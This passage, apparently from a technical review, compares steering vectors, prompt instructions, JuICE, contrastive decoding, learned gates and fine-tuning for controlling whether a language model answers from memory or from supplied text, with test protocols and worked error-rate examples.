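A vision-language model also needs rows for charts, labels and counting, tested with pictures that do not contradict what the model has memorised. The 3-point limit is a starting value, chosen because Raj found few usable steering strengths with a 1-point limit and little benefit from a 5-point limit. A medical or legal system would need tighter limits on some rows.

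Stricter limits on accuracy loss require tests with more questions. Suppose steering changes 3% of answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right on average, leaving overall accuracy the same. To have a 90% chance of showing that the loss is within a 3-point limit, a test needs about 700 questions. For a 1-point limit, it needs about 6,300.

Then proceed in this order:

1. **Choose the layer** using only the target behaviour, on cases that played no part in computing the vector.
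2. **Run a range of strengths.** Use zero and then a quarter, half, one, one and a half and two times the intended strength, in both directions. Report the length of the added vector as a share of the activation's length.
3. **Run the controls.** Use 20 random vectors of equal length and 20 vectors computed from the same examples with the labels shuffled. Add random vectors scaled to cause the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts. Include a written instruction that changes about as many answers as the vector does.
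4. **Select one strength.** Among those within every limit, take the one that changes the target behaviour most. Judge each limit by the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval, not by the average. If no strength qualifies, leave the model unsteered.
5. **Freeze every setting and test once on new questions.** Read a sample of full answers as well as the scores.

Comparing the real steering vector with random or shuffled ones helps to explain why steering lowers scores on other tasks. In Raj's experiments, which steered both towards and away from each behaviour, the real vectors moved the behaviour's probability by an average of 12 points in the intended direction, while all three kinds of random or shuffled vector had almost no effect on it. If random vectors still lower mathematics scores as much as the real one does, the cause is probably the size of the change to the activations,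 and a lower strength may help. If only the real vector lowers them, the cause is its direction, and computing the vector from a different contrast is more promising.

Under the stopping rule, researchers testing different strengths stop increasing the strength in a given direction as soon as the whole confidence interval for any test lies beyond its limit. In the final test, they accept the vector only if every interval lies within its limit, and reject it if any interval lies wholly beyond. An interval that crosses the limit means there were too few questions to decide, so they run one further batch of a size fixed in advance and reject the vector if the combined result is still unclear. They do not reuse the same questions after adjusting the strength.

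Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Ong and colleagues correct for this statistically when they count side effects. For a decision about one vector, it is simpler to repeat any surprising result on new prompts before trying to explain it.

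## Choosing between steering, instructions and fine-tuning

Even if a steering vector passes every side-effect test, an instruction in the prompt or fine-tuning might work better. The choice depends on what access someone has to the model, how many of their queries contain a conflict, and how often the supplied source is right in those cases.

### Which source should win

Li, Chen and Tong argue that neither a model's memory nor its prompt is always correct, and their method, JuICE, lets the user choose which to steer the model towards. How often memory is right depends heavily on the questions. In *SPARK*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 19,277 questions without any passage, and it answered 61% correctly. It answered 81% of the quiz-show questions correctly but only 20% of those about particular news articles. Always following the passage would therefore suit the news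 questions better than the quiz questions.

Images raise the same problem, since someone may have edited them. The review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that when an image is ambiguous, suppressing the language prior can remove a useful inference. For example, the prior could help a model infer that a blurred object beside a dinner plate is probably a fork.

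A model could also report the disagreement instead of resolving it. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) tests which answer five models choose and whether they mention the conflict in their answer or reasoning. Steering studies mostly ignore whether the model mentions the conflict. When Lou and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards memory on a question about the Ninja Turtles, its answer changed from the passage's 1999 to the correct 1984. At an intermediate strength, it wrote that the first comic came out in 1984, "not 1999". That may be the most useful of the three replies, but their scoring doesn't count an answer containing both dates as a success for either source.

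### What each method needs

Contrastive decoding runs the model with and without the evidence and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of logits:

adjusted logit = (1 + a) × logit with evidence − a × logit without evidence

Suppose the prompt says that Paris is in England. This statement lowers the logit of "France" from 6 to 4 and raises the logit of "England" from 0 to 3, so the model would normally still answer "France". With a = 1, the adjusted logits are 2 for "France" and 6 for "England", so the model answers "England".

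| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | the prompt | a few dozen tokens | delete the text |
| Contrastive decoding | logits for every token | a second run | switch it off |
| JuICE | attention-head outputs | a second run | switch it off |
| Fact editing | weights | none | restore the old weights |
| Fine-tuning | weights, or a provider's training service | none | restore the old weights |
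| Steering vector | activations | almost none | switch it off |

Even a detailed instruction adds few tokens to the input. The prompts that *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compares with steering average 93 tokens, fewer than many retrieved passages contain.

The simplest way to make a model answer a whole question from memory is to remove the document from the prompt. Steering towards memory is worth considering only when the model needs the document for something else, such as summarising an article before criticising it.

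Fact editing suits a few known errors, such as the name of an official who has left office, but it scales poorly to conflicts that nobody has listed in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues also point out that methods for locating a stored fact often disagree about where it is, and that the resulting edits can be brittle.

Lou and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work on models available only through an interface that hides activations. Customers of such a service can write instructions and use any fine-tuning it offers, but only the company running the model can steer it. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, but did not test source choice. The experiments compared here used benchmark questions. Li, Huang and colleagues leave tests on noisier, real-world retrieval systems to future work.

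### Instructions against steering

The best-known comparison, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), favours instructions. It tested ways of making Gemma-2 2B and 9B work a given concept into their responses. Prompting beat every existing steering method, fine-tuning came second, and SAEs were not competitive. Methods that read activations, such as taking the difference between average activations, did best on a separate task, detecting whether a concept was present. This suggests that activations may help in deciding when to steer, even where steering with them works poorly.

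Steering has done better in later papers. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) reports that selecting features by their effect on the output nearly tripled SAE scores on the same benchmark. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) states in its subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". Its comparison may favour steering, because it tunes the steering strength for each feature and the prompts have no equivalent setting. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), an intervention trained to imitate a prompt's effect on activations outscored both prompting and several versions of LoRA, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Adding steering to a prompt also improved instruction-following, though it made the text less coherent in some models.

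AxBench measures whether a response expresses a concept, so it doesn't show which method best controls source choice. The direct evidence is mixed. Steering beat written instructions in untuned models in the experiments by Minder and colleagues and on the WhatIfVis pictures. But SpARE's lead over worked examples in the prompt was sometimes only a point or two.

How the prompt presents evidence can have a larger effect than steering. In the authority tests by Shih and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B followed a claim more often when the prompt stated it as definite than when the prompt called it a rumour and steering was applied. For anyone who controls how documents enter the prompt, labelling them as verified or unverified is therefore worth trying before computing a vector.

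### Running the model twice

JuICE, short for "Just Run Twice", tries to solve the problem that attention heads can change roles when the input changes or when an edit alters an earlier layer. It works as follows:

1. Take four example prompts covering several kinds of conflict. Scale each head's output up or down on its own and record the change in the probability of the target answer.
2. Discard any head that lowers this probability for any kind of conflict. Keep the best five in smaller models or the best ten in larger ones.
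3. Run the model on a new question without edits and save the outputs of these heads.
4. Run it again, adding a multiple of each saved output to the head's new output. The multiple is positive for heads that help when strengthened and negative for heads that help when weakened. A validation set determines its size.

The saved outputs matter because a head's effect can change between runs. Suppose a late head copies from the prompt in the first run and adds 4 to the logit of the false answer. In the second run, an edit to an earlier head stops the copying, and the late head adds 3 to the logit of the true answer instead. Setting the late head to zero would remove that 3. JuICE subtracts the head's saved output from the first run, so its total contribution becomes −4 for the false answer and +3 for the true one. Li, Chen and Tong prove that such a reversal can occur in a simplified two-layer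 model.

The table shows accuracy when steering towards memory, averaged over six kinds of fact, such as capitals and company founders. "Single run" applies the edits without a preliminary run.

| Model | Method | No conflict | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | none | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| | instruction | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| | single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
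| | JuICE | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-2 7B | none | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| | instruction | 82.5% | 55.0% | 19.8% |
| | single run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| | JuICE | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

JuICE restores almost all of the accuracy that each model had without a conflict, using heads selected only on capitals. The comparison puts instructions at a disadvantage, because these are base models, which were not trained to follow instructions.

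When used to steer three models towards the text, JuICE averaged 66 to 67% across five tasks, compared with 41 to 51% for contrastive decoding. In four of the tasks, the model has to do things like end a proverb with the wrong word. On NQSwap, the only task with retrieved passages, JuICE led contrastive decoding by less than 2 points in Gemma and Llama-3 8B, but by 20 in Llama-2 7B.

Lou and colleagues later compared several methods on four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the averages on NQSwap:

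| Method | Answers from memory, steering towards memory | Answers from text, steering towards text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 46% |
| CK-PLUG | 60% | 58% |
| JuICE | 61% | 57% |
| SpARE | 60% | 58% |
| Lou and colleagues' vector | 63% | 59% |

CK-PLUG adjusts only the probabilities of the next token, yet it did about as well as the methods that edit activations. The differences are so small that access and cost are better reasons for choosing a method. Side effects also matter, since JuICE lowered the score in 23 of 28 combinations of task and model, usually by a point or two, on tasks such as using retrieved documents and following written rules.

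### Fine-tuning and a learned gate

Fine-tuning can teach a model to use both sources well, but it may damage other abilities. Li, Huang and colleagues compared it with SPARK, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a gate for each MLP block, where models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. The gate multiplies the block's output at each token by

g = 2 × sigmoid(w · h + b)

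Here h is the activation entering the block, and w and b are learned. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the gate can reduce a block's output to almost zero, leave it unchanged at g = 1, or nearly double it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gates add about 131,000 trainable numbers to the model's 8 billion.

The training set for Qwen3-8B has 14,265 examples. In about half of them, the model's memory is wrong and the passage supports the right answer. In the rest, the model's memory is right and the passage is misleading. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers in the required format, so nobody has to label how much each block should contribute.

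In Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average F1 score on six question-answering datasets from 56.0 to 65.5, but lowered the score on the MMLU exam questions by 5.1 points. SPARK raised F1 to 67.0 and lowered the MMLU score by 1.2 points. In Qwen3-8B, the unedited model already had an F1 score of 75.1, and neither fine-tuning (75.2) nor SPARK (75.9) improved it much. On ConfiQA, a separate set of passages that contradict the model's memory, fine-tuning cut the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about half, while SPARK raised it by 1 to 9 points. Fine-tuning outperformed steering on WhatIfVis, so its value probably depends on how closely the training examples match the eventual use.

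The Qwen3-8B results, split by which source is right, show where the gate helps. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the six datasets. Knowledgeable-R1 is a fine-tuning method designed for conflicts.

| Memory | Passage | Unedited | Knowledgeable-R1 | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| right | wrong | 41 | 41 | 52 |
| wrong | right | 66 | 66 | 66 |

SPARK gains about 12 points when the passage is wrong and loses nothing on average when the passage is right. An unchanged average could hide equal numbers of corrected answers and newly wrong ones, which Li, Huang and colleagues do not count. The "wrong" passages are search results on a similar subject that lack the right answer, such as a passage about the footballer Peter Ford for a question about Joe Ford. The result therefore shows that the gate helps when the text is unhelpful, but not that it would help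 against a convincing false statement.

Nearly all of the benefit depends on adjusting the gate to the input. On three of the datasets, Qwen3-1.7B scored 59.9 unedited, 60.2 with fixed gates and 69.1 with the full method. However, rewarding only the answer format raised the same model to 65.2, so more than half of the full method's gain may have little to do with choosing sources.

### Steering only where there is a conflict

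Conditional steering adds a detector to an ordinary vector:

1. Run the model up to a middle layer and read the activation at the last token.
2. Use a classifier to estimate whether the supplied evidence contradicts memory.
3. If the score exceeds a threshold, add the steering vector. Otherwise, let the model continue unchanged.

Zhao and colleagues found that simple classifiers detected such conflicts best in the middle layers, early enough to steer in the same run. Steering strength can also vary with the input instead of being switched on or off. *Dr. No* (2026), which steers vision-language models to decline unanswerable questions, sets the strength for each input from the average strength of a few relevant SAE features. The stated reason is that constant steering may make a model refuse too often and lower its accuracy on answerable questions.

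Detecting a conflict doesn't show which source to trust. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) tests signals for setting the direction of contrastive decoding. Checking whether adding the passage changes the most probable token was barely better than chance, while checking whether it makes the model more confident worked much better. The weakness of the confidence signal is that a well-written falsehood can also make a model confident.

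A classifier that reads SPARK's gate settings in Qwen3-8B distinguishes cases where the model's memory is right from cases where the passage is right with an AUC of 0.71, which gives some idea of how hard it is to choose between them. If the classifier's scores in the two groups are normally distributed with equal variance, it would be wrong about 35% of the time in each group.

In gated steering, the detector that triggers the vector may matter more than the vector itself. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) describes gated steering to stop an AI agent from asking unnecessary questions. In one model, a vector for writing style reduced an overseer's interventions by 89%, compared with 63% for the vector for the behaviour itself, and the gate kept both from acting on other inputs. An instruction not to ask unnecessary questions slightly increased interventions in all three repetitions of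 the test. These results concern agents, not factual answers, but they show why a gated vector can succeed without representing source choice.

Users without access to activations can prompt the model to check for a contradiction. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) does this and sends only high-conflict questions to a longer procedure, which elicits both the model's own answer and the document's. Eliciting the model's own answer first may shift the outcome, since *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* treats prior commitment to an answer as one of the conditions under which memory competes with the document.

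### Repaired and broken answers in 1,000 queries

An example shows how much a detector can save when conflicts are rare. Consider a system that steers towards its documents. All the numbers in this list are assumptions:

- Of 1,000 queries, 50 (5%) contain a conflict, and the document is right in all 50.
- Without steering, the model answers 25 of the conflicts and all 950 other queries correctly.
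- Steering repairs 80% of the wrong answers it is applied to and breaks none of the 25 right answers in conflicts.
- Steering breaks 10% of the right answers it is applied to when there is no conflict.

The 10% is close to what Lou and colleagues measured. When they steered towards the context on questions that a model had answered correctly without any passage, 8 to 15% of the answers were no longer correct, depending on the dataset. When they steered towards memory, the figure was 2 to 19%. The damage might be smaller when the prompt contains a helpful document.

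The detection and false-alarm rates in the table are also assumptions, and the counts are expected values.

| Policy | Conflicts detected | False alarms | Queries steered | Repaired | Broken | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer always | – | – | 1,000 | 20 | 95 | −75 |
| Weak detector | 65% | 35% | 365 | 13 | 33 | −20 |
| Better detector | 80% | 10% | 135 | 16 | 9.5 | +6.5 |
| Cautious detector | 80% | 2% | 59 | 16 | 2 | +14 |
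| Perfect detector | 100% | 0% | 50 | 20 | 0 | +20 |

Even the better detector triggers steering on 95 queries that have no conflict and only 40 that do, so reducing false alarms is worth more than catching the remaining conflicts. *GAPS* (2026), a gating method tested on reducing toxic text, makes a similar point. Its gate assumes by default that wanted and unwanted content are equally likely, but someone who expects mostly harmless inputs could lower the assumed probability of unwanted content so that the gate acts less often.

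The assumed repair rate of 80% is optimistic. In Lou and colleagues' tests on NQSwap, steering towards the text converted a net 12 to 30% of the answers that did not already follow it. At 30%, steering with the better detector would repair 6 answers and break 9.5, while steering with the cautious one would repair 4 more than it broke. Steering every query makes more sense when conflicts are common. At the original 80% repair rate, it repairs as many answers as it breaks when conflicts make up 20% of queries.

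In conflicts where the document is wrong and the model's memory is right, steering towards the document breaks answers at the same rate as it repairs them in other conflicts. The cautious detector loses all of its advantage once the document is wrong in about 44% of conflicts, and a more accurate conflict detector would barely help.

The first things to measure in a real system are therefore how often queries produce a conflict and how often the document is right when they do. A random sample of 400 queries would estimate a 5% conflict rate to within about 2 percentage points. But it would contain only about 20 conflicts, so if the document were right in 80% of them, the margin of error on that figure would be about 18 points. Narrowing that margin to 8 points would take about 100 conflicts, or 2,000 queries.
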